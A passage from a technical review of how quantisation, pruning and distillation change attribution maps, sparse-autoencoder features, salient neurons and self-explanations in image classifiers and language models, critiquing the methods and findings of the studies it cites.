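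In the same experiment, the 2-bit model showed no concentrated dependence on any token, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as a breakdown of processing. But that model already gave the correct answer a probability close to zero, so erasing a vector could hardly lower it further, whichever tokens the model was using. Recording how erasure changes the answer the model actually gave would avoid this problem.

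Existing methods allow a more direct test. Marwah and colleagues measured how much attention a model gives to a passage containing the evidence for an answer. The passage received five to ten times as much attention at the front of the prompt as in the middle or at the end. They did not use this measure to compare precisions. Repeating the measurement with the 16-bit and 4-bit models would show whether rounding moves attention away from the evidence, and deleting the passages that gained attention would show whether the answers depend on them.

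## Comparisons of attribution maps before and after compression

Convolutional networks have no attention weights, so researchers compare attribution maps from before and after compression to see whether what the network attends to has changed. These maps often change much more than accuracy does. The size of the change depends heavily on the network and the attribution method. Some of the change comes from the attribution method or the conversion software rather than from a change in how the network uses the image.

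### Five image classifiers at 8 and 4 bits

Rabbi and colleagues compared attribution maps for five convolutional networks before and after compression. They fine-tuned the networks on two tasks, telling pizza from steak in 1,250 photographs and bikes from bicycles in 1,000 photographs from Bangladesh. They then used GPFQ, a post-training method, to round the weights to 8 or 4 bits, and left the activations at full precision. GPFQ chooses each neuron's rounded weights to keep the layer's output close to the original.

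The table gives the average similarity between the maps of the quantised and full-precision networks. "Overlap" is the intersection-over-union of the top 20 per cent of pixels in each map. The overlap expected by chance is about 0.11.

| Network | Grad-CAM correlation, 8 bits | 4 bits | LIME correlation, 8 bits | 4 bits | LIME overlap, 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.799 | 0.780 |
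| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.831 | 0.692 | 0.439 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.825 | 0.556 | 0.432 | 0.235 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.748 | 0.384 | 0.284 | 0.168 | 0.146 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.228 | 0.109 | 0.143 | 0.128 |

DenseNet161's maps hardly changed, even at 4 bits. At 8 bits, EfficientNet-B0's LIME maps shared only about 25 per cent of their marked pixels with the originals (an overlap of 0.143), compared with 20 per cent for random maps. Its Grad-CAM maps changed less, sharing about 64 per cent (an overlap of 0.473).

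The maps for some images change much more than the average. DenseNet161's Grad-CAM correlation at 8 bits has a mean of 0.977 and a standard deviation of 0.147. That could happen if about 2 per cent of the images had a correlation near zero and the rest had a correlation near one.

The paper's title refers to "same predictions", but Rabbi and colleagues report only a marginal fall in accuracy and give no figure for any individual network. EfficientNet-B0 may have lost more accuracy than the others. Its confidence on the bicycle photograph dropped sharply, so its output changed considerably for at least one image. If its output changed that much for many images, the large change in its maps would be less surprising, and a careful accuracy test might also have revealed the problem.

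### How much of the disagreement comes from rounding

Over the same range of values, the steps of a 4-bit grid are 17 times as wide as those of an 8-bit grid. If the maps changed in proportion to the rounding error, the 8-bit maps would be much closer to the originals than the 4-bit maps. ResNet18's LIME maps roughly fit this pattern, but EfficientNet-B0's Grad-CAM correlation was already down to 0.670 at 8 bits and fell only to 0.593 at 4 bits.

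DenseNet161 fits even less well, because the LIME maps of its 8-bit and 4-bit versions correlate more strongly with each other (0.994) than either does with the original. The small difference from the original may therefore come from something the two quantised versions share, such as a step in the conversion software. Such a step may also explain the low agreement in the Llama models.

LIME's random sampling is another possible source of disagreement. Rabbi and colleagues do not report running LIME twice on the same unchanged network, so we don't know how much its maps differ through sampling alone. If each map is the sum of a true pattern and independent noise, the noise would need 3.4 times the variance of the true pattern to lower the correlation to 0.228 by itself. DenseNet161's correlation of 0.987 rules out that much noise in its maps, but the amount can differ between networks. When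 greying out parts of an image hardly changes a network's output, LIME has little signal to fit, and its coefficients depend more on which altered copies it drew. If the experiment used the same altered copies for both networks, this noise would cancel, and the disagreement would reflect real, though possibly small, differences in output.

An earlier study, *Quantization Effects on Neural Networks Perception* (Kerkouri, Tliba and colleagues, 2024), provides a rough check on how much the procedure contributes. It used Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, to compare maps for 10,000 ImageNet photographs at 16 and 8 bits. The table gives their correlations with the full-precision maps.

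| Network | 16 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet-1.0 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| VGG-16 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

A 16-bit grid is 257 times finer than an 8-bit one, so rounding to 16 bits should leave the maps almost identical. The 16-bit correlations of 0.75 to 0.94 suggest that the procedure also changed the maps in some other way. VGG-16 has the same correlation at both precisions, so 8-bit rounding had no visible effect on its correlation. For EfficientNet-B0, the fall from 0.75 to 0.46 is a better estimate of the effect of 8-bit rounding than the fall from 1 to 0.46.

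The gradients may be part of the problem. Kerkouri and colleagues used PyTorch's simulated quantiser because the library's other quantisation modes do not pass gradients. A simulated quantiser substitutes a gradient that ignores the rounding, so the resulting map combines that gradient with activations from the rounded network. In *Saliency Assisted Quantization for Neural Networks* (2024), Rezabeyk, Beigzad and colleagues used substitute gradients to train networks at 2 and 4 bits on small images of digits and clothing. They report that both accuracy and map quality fell at lower precision.

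Both comparisons found EfficientNet-B0 to be the most sensitive network. A substitute gradient cannot be the only reason, because Rabbi and colleagues rounded only the weights and so did not need one for their Grad-CAM maps. Neither study's explanation is convincing. Rabbi and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to compound scaling, a rule for enlarging a network's depth, width and image size together, but B0 is the base version that the rule enlarges to produce the others. Kerkouri and colleagues attribute it to a simple sequence of layers without the shortcut connections found in other networks, but EfficientNet-B0 has them too.

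The 2024 study found a correlation of 0.56 for DenseNet-121 at 8 bits, while the 2026 study found 0.977 for DenseNet161. The earlier experiment rounded activations as well as weights and used a smaller DenseNet on a 1,000-class task. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so Rabbi and colleagues' recommendation to use DenseNet161 where explanations matter may not hold outside their set-up.

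*Evaluating the Use of Interpretable Quantized Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource-Constrained Deployment* (Rogers, De La Iglesia and Zebin, 2023) compared four networks with their 8-bit versions on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. It used EigenCAM, which maps the main pattern of variation in the last layer's activations without using gradients. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 2.6 points. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the typical difference between the maps was 29 for ResNet18 and between 80 and 97 for the other networks. Two unrelated maps with evenly spread brightness values would differ by about 104.

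These differences may overstate the change. EigenCAM determines the main pattern in the activations only up to its sign, so nearly identical activations can produce a map and its negative unless the software corrects for this. Rogers and colleagues do not describe a correction. For ResNet18, the 5 per cent of images with the largest differences had an average difference of 148, five times the overall average, which could happen if a few maps had flipped sign. EigenCAM also does not depend on the predicted class, so a change in its map may not reflect a change in the evidence for the prediction.

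In the workshop paper *Understanding the Impact of Quantization on Model Explainability*, Chung, Kim and Choi (2025) tried to find which layers cause the maps to change. They rounded VGG-16, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 to 4 bits one layer at a time, from input to output, and after each step compared the maps for 500 ImageNet photographs with those from the original network. They made the maps with Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards and divides it among the inputs of each layer. Rounding the early layers reduced the similarity between maps most, although the errors in the activations grew most in later layers. Chung and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the early layers at higher precision.

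The order of rounding may have contributed to this result. The early layers were rounded first, when the map was still identical to the original, and the later layers were rounded after it had already changed. Rounding each layer with all others at full precision would test the advice more directly.

LRP maps changed least in this experiment. This could mean that LRP is a better guide to the quantised network, or that it is less sensitive to changes in the network. An edge detector, for example, would produce the same map before and after compression because it ignores the network.

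### Agreement with the original and faithfulness to the compressed network

Chung and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean the similarity between the two maps, which measures agreement with the original network. This differs from faithfulness to the compressed network, which a map has if it identifies the parts of the image that the compressed network's output depends on.

Agreement between two attribution maps and faithfulness to the networks they explain are separate properties, and either can occur without the other. Suppose a network recognises bicycles by the front wheel, and its compressed version uses the back wheel. Faithful maps of the two networks would not overlap. If someone reused the original network's map to explain the compressed network, the two maps would agree perfectly, but the explanation of the compressed network would be wrong.

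To measure faithfulness, Rabbi and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests, recording each network's confidence in the class the full-precision network predicted. The area under each curve measures the average confidence. The table gives the insertion area minus the deletion area, which is larger for more faithful maps.

| Network | Grad-CAM, original | 8 bits | 4 bits | LIME, original | 8 bits | 4 bits |
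|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.110 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| VGG19 | 0.341 | 0.341 | 0.337 | 0.425 | 0.406 | 0.336 |
| ResNet18 | 0.263 | 0.266 | 0.254 | 0.127 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.312 | 0.332 | 0.293 | 0.056 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.243 | 0.309 | 0.291 | 0.156 | 0.179 | 0.141 |

EfficientNet-B0's 8-bit LIME maps barely agreed with the originals but scored slightly higher for faithfulness. DenseNet161's 8-bit maps agreed almost perfectly with the originals, but both sets scored low for faithfulness. MobileNetV2's original maps had the lowest faithfulness score of all, 0.056, so its correlation of 0.384 measures how similar the quantised maps were to maps that explained little.

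Rabbi and colleagues infer from the stable scores that quantisation did not noticeably change the features behind the original predictions. This does not follow, because they tested each network with its own maps. In the bicycle example, both networks would score well even though they use different wheels. A direct test would delete the pixels that the original network's map ranks highest and measure the effect on the compressed network. If the compressed network's confidence fell as fast as the original's, it would still depend on those pixels.

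The scores also lack a comparison with random maps. Even a random order of pixels could score above zero, because insertion starts from a blurred image that the network may already recognise and deletion ends with a black one. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of a pruned vision transformer, makes this comparison on 2,000 images and reports that the original network's maps beat random ones by 0.20 on the insertion test. Fine-tuning the network without pruning it raised this margin to 0.32, so further training alone can make maps look more faithful. The result also depends on the score used. Maps from pruned networks trained with distillation beat random ones by a wider margin than the original's did, but their insertion scores were slightly lower than the original's when divided by the network's confidence in the unaltered image.

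In Rogers and colleagues' tests on the images whose maps had changed most, quantisation had no consistent effect on deletion and insertion scores. Deletion scores improved for two of the four quantised networks and got worse for the other two, while insertion scores got worse for three of the four. Object localisation scores of 27 to 31 per cent rose by only 0.02 to 0.11 percentage points after quantisation, which is too little to support Rogers and colleagues' conclusion that quantised networks locate objects better.

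### Images whose predicted label changed

Rabbi and colleagues looked separately at images that the full-precision network classified correctly and the quantised one did not. At 8 bits, the average correlation between the two versions' Grad-CAM maps of these images was negative for every network, ranging from −0.63 to −0.05 on the food images and from −0.36 to −0.11 on the vehicles. They conclude that when quantisation changes the predicted label, the network has usually switched to different parts of the image.

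There may be a simpler explanation if each map shows the evidence for the network's own prediction. In a task with two classes, evidence for pizza is evidence against steak. Let S be the weighted sum of feature maps for "pizza" before Grad-CAM removes the negative values. If the score for "steak" is roughly the negative of the score for "pizza", the weighted sum for "steak" is roughly −S. The "pizza" map then shows where S is positive and the "steak" map shows where it is negative, so the two should overlap little, if at all.

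A tiny change in a borderline image could therefore reverse the map even if the network weighed every part of the image almost as before. The negative average correlations fit this explanation well, since unrelated maps would have correlations around zero. Rabbi and colleagues do not state which class they used for the quantised network's maps. Drawing both maps for the same class would show whether this explanation is correct.

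### Pruning and distillation

In *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) compressed a VGG16 network trained on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with outlines of the objects. To exclude the effect of wrong answers, they examined only photographs that each network labelled correctly. In the original network, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map lay inside the object's outline in 80.2 per cent of cases. This fell to 75.4 per cent after pruning 97 per cent of the individual weights, to 75.3 per cent after pruning whole filters, and to 67.3 per cent in a distilled student with about one-fiftieth of the weights.

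Park and colleagues describe this as a change in attention without a change in predictions. That is true of the photographs they selected, but the compressed networks performed worse overall. Mean average precision, a measure of how well a network ranks the correct labels, fell from 91.8 to 87.4, 83.8 and 76.9 respectively.

The maps changed much less on ImageNet. Pruning 60 per cent of the weights left accuracy almost unchanged at 73.3 per cent. The maps' cosine similarity to the originals was 0.975, and the brightest point lay inside the object in 91.2 per cent of cases, compared with 91.9 per cent before pruning. Park and colleagues suspect that ImageNet is easier because most of its photographs have one object in the centre. The lighter pruning may also explain the smaller change.

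Moderate pruning can also improve attribution maps. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) pruned a ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes. After each round of pruning, they reset the surviving weights to their starting values and retrained the network. Accuracy stayed between 83.1 and 85.6 per cent up to 70 per cent pruning, compared with 84.2 per cent for the unpruned network.

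The maps became sparser, meaning that fewer pixels accounted for most of the attribution. Sparsity peaked at about 10 per cent pruning for plain gradients and 20 per cent for integrated gradients. To test faithfulness, Suwal and colleagues measured how fast accuracy fell as they replaced the highest-ranked pixels with values estimated from their neighbours, which avoids leaving black patches in the image. By this test, plain gradients were most faithful at 20 per cent pruning. Integrated gradients hardly improved up to 20 per cent and were most faithful at 50 to 70 per cent.

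At those higher rates, the integrated-gradients maps looked noisier, so the clearest-looking maps were not the most faithful. Suwal and colleagues also grouped the network's activations for the class "parachute" into recurring visual patterns. Up to 20 per cent pruning, the most important patterns showed canopies and sky. From 30 per cent onwards, they increasingly mixed parachutes with unrelated textures and water. The evidence for this change comes from visual inspection of one class.

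Because each pruned network was trained again, pruning may not be the only cause of these changes. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compares Grad-CAM maps from networks trained with different random seeds. The same comparison on unpruned ResNet-18 networks would show how much the maps vary through training alone.

Faithfulness can also survive heavier pruning. In *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations*, Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues (2025) pruned networks that label every pixel of a scene and estimate distances or the angles of surfaces. When they removed individual weights, the Grad-CAM maps stayed about equally faithful up to 90 per cent pruning. When they removed whole channels or filters, faithfulness fell sooner, roughly together with performance. They conclude that the risk is small because nobody would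 deploy the networks with unfaithful maps. But they measured how well the maps explain each pruned network, so the pruned networks could still rely on different parts of the scene than the original network did.

At extreme pruning rates, Grad-CAM can fail. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) reports that in medical image classifiers, removing the smallest weights largely preserved the strength of the activations but ruined the maps, because the gradients that Grad-CAM uses to weight the feature maps had collapsed. A map ruined this way is weak evidence that the network now relies on a different part of the image. SNIP, a pruning method that keeps the weights to which the training loss is most sensitive, preserved the maps better.

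In distillation, the student often has a different design from the teacher. *Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich, 2024) compares a ResNet-50 teacher with MobileNetV3-small students that have a tenth as many weights. The teacher's accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes was 81.5 per cent, and the students averaged between 80.5 and 84.4 per cent. The teacher scored higher than the students on three of four measures of saliency map quality.

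Wilfling and colleagues also trained the small network on the correct labels alone. Its maps scored better than those of the distilled students, which suggests that imitating the teacher's outputs lowered map quality, apart from any effect of network size. The comparison with the teacher is less reliable, because the students' training included images with black patches and the teacher was ready-made, so tests that delete pixels may favour the students.

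*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) reports that removing attention layers from the language models Mistral 7B and Qwen-3 8B made the faithfulness of LIME explanations fluctuate, often more than accuracy did. The tests measure faithfulness by how much the model's confidence changes when the words LIME ranks highest are removed, or when only those words are kept. Removing layers also lowered the models' average confidence, which could account for part of the fluctuation.

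### Training a compressed network to keep its maps

Park and colleagues also developed a way to preserve the original maps. While the compressed network trains, an added penalty compares its map M_c with the original network's map M_o:

L_total = L + β ‖ M_c/‖M_c‖ − M_o/‖M_o‖ ‖

Here L is the ordinary training loss and β sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing each map by its norm removes differences in overall magnitude, so the penalty depends only on the pattern. The penalty was tested with three kinds of map, all from the last convolutional layer: the sum of the squared activations, the Grad-CAM map, and a Grad-CAM map that leaves out randomly chosen feature maps at each training step. The table gives the results for the smallest distilled student.

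| Training | Mean average precision | Brightest point inside object (%) | Cosine similarity to original map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 91.83 | 80.21 | – |
| Distillation only | 76.91 | 67.26 | 0.563 |
| With squared activations | 79.56 | 78.49 | 0.652 |
| With Grad-CAM | 80.14 | 79.59 | 0.813 |
| With Grad-CAM, random omissions | 80.86 | 79.12 | 0.842 |

The penalty improved predictions as well as maps. Matching the squared activations put each map's brightest point back on the object in almost as many photographs as with the original network, but the maps still differed considerably from the originals.

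A high Grad-CAM similarity is weak evidence here because the training optimised it, so maps that the training did not target are more informative. With LRP, the brightest point lay inside the object in 65.5 per cent of cases for the original network, 53.4 per cent for the ordinary student and 64.1 per cent for the student trained with random omissions. Training with random omissions also recovered part of the drop measured with two other attribution methods. This makes it less likely that the student learned only to imitate Grad-CAM maps.

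Park and colleagues then deleted the highest-ranked pixels from all the training images and trained a separate classifier on what remained. Deleting the pixels ranked highest by the matched student's maps reduced that classifier's performance almost as much as deleting those ranked highest by the original network's maps. The test shows that the marked pixels contain useful information about the label, but not that the student uses it, because a different network did the classifying. The maps also record only location, so a student could match them while relying on an object's colour where the original relied on its shape.

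## Neurons, learned features and self-explanations in compressed language models

Attribution maps show only which words a language model relies on, so they could look identical for two models that rely on the same word, one for its meaning and the other for its initial capital letter. To tell such cases apart, researchers study the models' internal activations. They also ask models to explain their answers, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached the answer.

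### Sparse autoencoders

In a transformer, each token has a vector that every layer reads and adds to. The vector's individual entries are hard to interpret because language models appear to represent more properties of a text than the vector has entries, and so spread each property over many entries. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, much simpler network that rewrites the vector as a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each position in the list is a feature, which people can often name by looking at the tokens that activate it, such as city names or closing brackets in code.

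Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, describe the calculation in two steps. An encoder turns the vector x into features h, and a decoder turns the features back into an approximation of the vector:

h = σ(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

The function σ sets negative or small values to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to minimise

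‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sum of the absolute feature activations, multiplied by a constant λ, and pushes most activations to zero. Training does not change the language model.

### How many features survive rounding

In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) used published autoencoders to compare language models before and after rounding their weights. Each autoencoder had been trained on the full-precision model and was kept frozen. Duan ran both versions of the model on the same Wikipedia text, passed their vectors at one layer through the autoencoder, and calculated the Pearson correlation between each feature's activations in the two versions. Duan included only features that were active in the original model on more than 0.1 per cent of tokens, which left 7,144 of 16,384 in Gemma-2-2B.

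A feature "survived" if its correlation was above 0.9, was "degraded" if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and was "damaged" if it was below 0.5. Suppose a feature has activations of 0, 0, 5, 0 and 2 on five tokens. If rounding changes the 2 to 0, the correlation is 0.92 and the feature survives. If the 2 moves to the second token instead, the correlation is 0.79 and the feature is degraded. Because correlation ignores scale, the measure doesn't detect when all of a feature's activations shrink by the same factor.

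The table gives the results as percentages for Gemma-2-2B and for Pythia-70M, which has about a thirtieth as many weights. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so a decrease is an improvement.

| Bits | Gemma: survived | Degraded | Damaged | Perplexity change | Pythia: survived | Degraded | Damaged | Perplexity change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1 | 0.9 | 0 | +2.6 | 98.3 | 1.7 | 0 | +1.0 |
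| 7 | 81.3 | 18.7 | 0 | −5.6 | 86.3 | 13.7 | 0 | +2.3 |
| 6 | 51.3 | 48.7 | 0 | +4.0 | 62.4 | 36.6 | 1.0 | +14.7 |
| 5 | 27.7 | 66.4 | 5.9 | +17.7 | 38.0 | 49.5 | 12.6 | +71.2 |
| 4 | 12.4 | 32.9 | 54.7 | +46.1 | 14.5 | 47.8 | 37.7 | +371.1 |

At 6 bits, only about half of Gemma's active features survived, but none were damaged. The table's perplexity figures come from a test that split the text into short blocks (256 tokens for Gemma) and started each one without context. At 6 bits, perplexity rose by 4.0 per cent in that test but fell by 3.5 per cent in a second test that gave Gemma up to 2,048 tokens of context. At 7 bits, it fell in both tests.

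Duan concludes that perplexity can miss changes inside the model, and the results support this. However, the model's outputs changed along with its features. Duan found that Gemma's scores for each possible next token changed by an average of 0.31 at 8 bits, 0.58 at 7 bits and 1.00 at 6 bits. A token-by-token comparison of outputs would therefore have detected the change without an autoencoder.

The baseline is also a problem. Full-precision Gemma had a perplexity of 459 in the short blocks, compared with 68 for the much smaller Pythia. The two models divide text into tokens differently, so their perplexities are not strictly comparable, but such a large gap suggests a fault in how the test presented text to Gemma. The feature measurements used the same set-up. Even with more context, Gemma's perplexity was 46, and a slight improvement from there is weak evidence that a well-functioning model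 would also have improved.

### How much depends on the cut-offs and the quantiser

Gemma's median correlation at 6 bits was 0.903, close to the cut-off of 0.9, so moving the cut-off slightly would considerably change the number of features counted as surviving. Duan tried other cut-offs only on Pythia, where 80.1 per cent of features survived at 0.80, 62.4 per cent at 0.90 and 44.4 per cent at 0.95. It is safer to say that the typical Gemma feature kept a correlation of about 0.9 than that half the features were lost.

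The choice of layer matters even more. At 6 bits, 99.95 per cent of Pythia's features survived at layer 2 but 62.4 per cent at layer 4, probably because rounding errors build up from layer to layer. Duan measured Gemma only at layer 12.

Duan used plain round-to-nearest quantisation, with one scale per output channel set by the channel's largest weight. GPTQ and AWQ choose the rounded weights or the scales to reduce the error in each layer's output. They would probably preserve more features at the same number of bits, but Duan did not test them.

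Weakly active features were the least likely to survive. Among the quarter of Gemma's features with the lowest peak activation, 5 per cent survived at 6 bits, compared with 92 per cent of the quarter with the highest. Duan explains this as rounding noise drowning out weak signals. The autoencoder may add to the effect, because Gemma's sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero, so a tiny change in the model can switch off a feature that was just above the threshold.

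Duan also pruned Gemma by removing about 16 per cent of its weights, starting with the smallest. This raised perplexity by roughly as much as 6-bit rounding. Under pruning 61.4 per cent of features failed, compared with 48.7 per cent under rounding, and nearly every feature that failed under rounding also failed under pruning. The two sets of failed features had an intersection-over-union of 0.79, almost the highest possible for sets of these sizes. Weak features may be sensitive to any disturbance. Adding random noise of the same size to the weights would test whether compression does anything more specific.

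Duan compared the full-precision model with itself, and every correlation was 1. This rules out software errors but doesn't provide a useful noise floor, because the same model must produce the same activations on the same text.

### Whether an autoencoder transfers to a compressed model

In 2025, Gupte and colleagues had reached the more reassuring conclusion that it may be unnecessary to train a new autoencoder for every compressed model. They pruned half the weights in the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B with Wanda, a method that deletes the weights with the lowest product of weight size and typical input size. They then compared the original autoencoder with a new one trained on the pruned model. At layer 12 of Gemma, the original autoencoder's reconstructions of the pruned model's token vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.918 to the real ones,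 and the new autoencoder's had 0.938.

The gap was wider for the output of the feed-forward network, where the original autoencoder explained 63 per cent of the variance and the new one 75 per cent. But these figures may not be comparable, because the language model's own prediction loss, which does not depend on the autoencoder, was 5.06 in one case and 3.13 in the other.

The two studies measured different things, so both could be right even if they had used the same compression method. Reconstruction quality depends mainly on strong features, because they contribute most to the vector, whereas Duan's survival rate counts every active feature equally, and the weak ones changed most. Reconstruction can also stay good when the active features change. If a token activated "French city" before compression and "European capital" afterwards, the autoencoder could reconstruct both vectors well.

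Gupte and colleagues also tested whether altering a feature changes one fact, such as a city's country, without affecting others, such as its language. The new autoencoder did better on the token vectors for all three facts about cities, and the original did better on them for all three facts about Nobel laureates. The original features therefore still influence the pruned model's output. Because all the tests used the pruned model, they don't show whether the features influence it as much as they did before pruning.

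### Neurons that contribute most to an answer

Researchers can also examine neurons, the individual entries in the hidden layer of a feed-forward network, without training an autoencoder. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, applied integrated gradients to the neurons in the first, middle and last blocks of five models while the models answered yes-or-no questions from BoolQ. They counted the salient neurons, meaning those whose attribution was more than 80 per cent of the highest in their layer on at least one question, either for one token or summed over the whole question.

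| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Change from 16 to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 | +14% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 | +5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 | +9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 | −8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 | −25% |

Singh and Sajjad suggest that rounding noise makes small models spread their computation over more neurons, while larger models lose some of the rich, distributed representations they had at full precision. Llama-2-7B does not fit this pattern, and results from the other models don't support the explanation well either. The two smallest models had more salient neurons at 8 bits than at 4, although 4-bit rounding adds more noise. In Mistral, almost all of the decline occurred in the first block, where the count fell from 513 to 142, while the count in the middle block rose slightly.

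The count is also a poor guide to which neurons matter. It would stay the same if rounding replaced every salient neuron with a different one. It could rise merely because the strongest neuron in a layer became weaker, which would lower the threshold for counting the others as salient. Measuring the overlap between the sets of salient neurons at different precisions would avoid the first problem, and selecting a fixed number of top neurons would avoid the second.

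*Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) compared the same neurons in Qwen2.5-7B before and after quantisation. It estimated how much each neuron raised the log-probability of the correct answer to factual questions, such as who someone's father is. With every quantiser tested, the contributions fell most in the last two layers. The 300 feed-forward neurons that had contributed most in the original model also contributed less on average after quantisation.

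The method itself may produce part of both declines. The analysis covers four types of question chosen because accuracy had dropped on them, so the probability of the correct answer had probably fallen, and contributions to that probability would tend to fall with it. Choosing the top 300 neurons in the original model also favours neurons whose scores happened to be high there, and such scores tend to be lower in any second measurement. Repeating the comparison with the quantised model's top 300 would show how much of the decline is due to this selection.

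*Through a Compressed Lens* also reports an effect in the opposite direction. Some questions require an intermediate fact, such as a singer's name when the question asks for the singer's mother. Quantisation weakened the internal recall of this fact in most layers of the 7- and 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 models, but several quantised versions of the 72-billion-weight model recalled it better than the original.

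### From internal features to features of the input

Internal features can reveal changes in what a model relies on that attention weights and attribution maps miss, such as a switch from a word's meaning to its capital letter. A catalogue of named features also gives researchers specific things to look for.

However, a model does not necessarily use every active feature. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, report that whether a feature survived pruning did not necessarily predict how much the output depended on it. A degraded feature may therefore have been irrelevant to the answer, or later layers may have compensated for the change. Duan describes causal tests of how much the output depends on a feature as the next step.

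As with image patches, a feature's position doesn't show which part of the input activated it. A feature that is active on the last word of a question may be responding to a name in the first sentence. A frozen autoencoder also has a fixed list of features, so if compression makes the model respond to a new cue, the autoencoder has to represent it with a mixture of old features or leave it out of the reconstruction. Training a new autoencoder avoids this restriction, but earlier work that Duan cites found that autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds learn substantially different features.

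*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that small, heavily quantised language models could still write rare words that they could no longer define. It attributes this to definitions combining many features, so that a slight blurring of each adds up to a large error, while retrieving a single feature still works. This would reconcile the poor definitions with Duan's finding that most features degrade gradually, but *Saying, Not Knowing* did not examine the models' internal features.

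An experiment could connect the two levels by removing one cue from the input and measuring how much a feature and the answer change in the original and compressed models. Restoring the cue and setting the feature to zero would then show whether the cue affects the answer through that feature. If both interventions changed the compressed model's answer more than the original's, the compressed model would depend more heavily on the cue. The studies of survival rates and salient neurons did not include this test. Zhou and colleagues describe research on the internal mechanisms of quantised models as preliminary and limited to isolated tasks.

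### What compressed models write about their own reasons

A self-explanation is text in which a language model justifies its own answer. *Through a Compressed Lens* and a follow-up by several of the same researchers, *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), examine two forms of self-explanation. In a natural-language explanation, the model writes out its reasoning. In a counterfactual example, the model edits the input as little as possible so that its own answer should change. Both papers compare full-precision models with 4- and 8-bit versions.

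The effect on counterfactuals changed direction depending on how the researchers scored them. The table shows how often the edited text changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer on eSNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies or contradicts the second.

| Version | *Through a Compressed Lens* (%) | Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 82.0 | 64.8 |
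| bitsandbytes, 8 bits | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| bitsandbytes, 4 bits | 75.0 | 67.4 |
| GPTQ, 8 bits | 76.6 | 66.0 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 72.0 | 68.6 |
| AWQ | 74.4 | 67.6 |

Every quantised version did worse than the original in the 2025 paper and better in the 2026 paper. The fluency scores for all six versions match to two decimal places in both papers, so the texts were probably the same and the scoring rules different. If so, neither set of results is good evidence that quantisation itself improved or harmed the counterfactuals.

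People generally preferred the explanations from full-precision models, but not always. In *Through a Compressed Lens*, participants rated their trust in each explanation from 1 to 5. For counterfactuals from Qwen2.5-72B, the average fell from 4.30 at full precision to between 2.92 and 3.40 after quantisation. For natural-language explanations from Qwen2.5-32B, it fell from 3.41 to 2.55 with AWQ but rose to 3.51 with 8-bit GPTQ. The 2026 paper, with 48 participants, reports declines in trust and coherence of up to 8.5 per cent, compared with up to 4.4 per cent on automatic measures of quality. The 2025 paper concluded instead that automatic measures exaggerate the decline. In the 2026 study, ratings from different language models used as judges were consistent with one another, but they correlated weakly or even negatively with the participants' ratings.

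An explanation can be trusted and coherent without being true, so Wang, Feldhus and colleagues also measured faithfulness, meaning whether the explanation reflects what the answer depended on. One test inserts extra words into the input and counts an explanation as unfaithful if the answer changes and the explanation does not mention those words. Another adds examples that hint at a particular answer and checks whether the explanation mentions the hint. The third, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, and compares the two on a scale from −1 to 1.

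On average, quantisation lowered the three scores by 1.6 per cent, 3.8 per cent and 0.04. Faithfulness for counterfactuals, which means that the edited text produced the intended answer, fell by an average of 1.54 per cent. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the damage is modest and quantisation is still a viable way to compress models, but they recommend checking explanations for each application.

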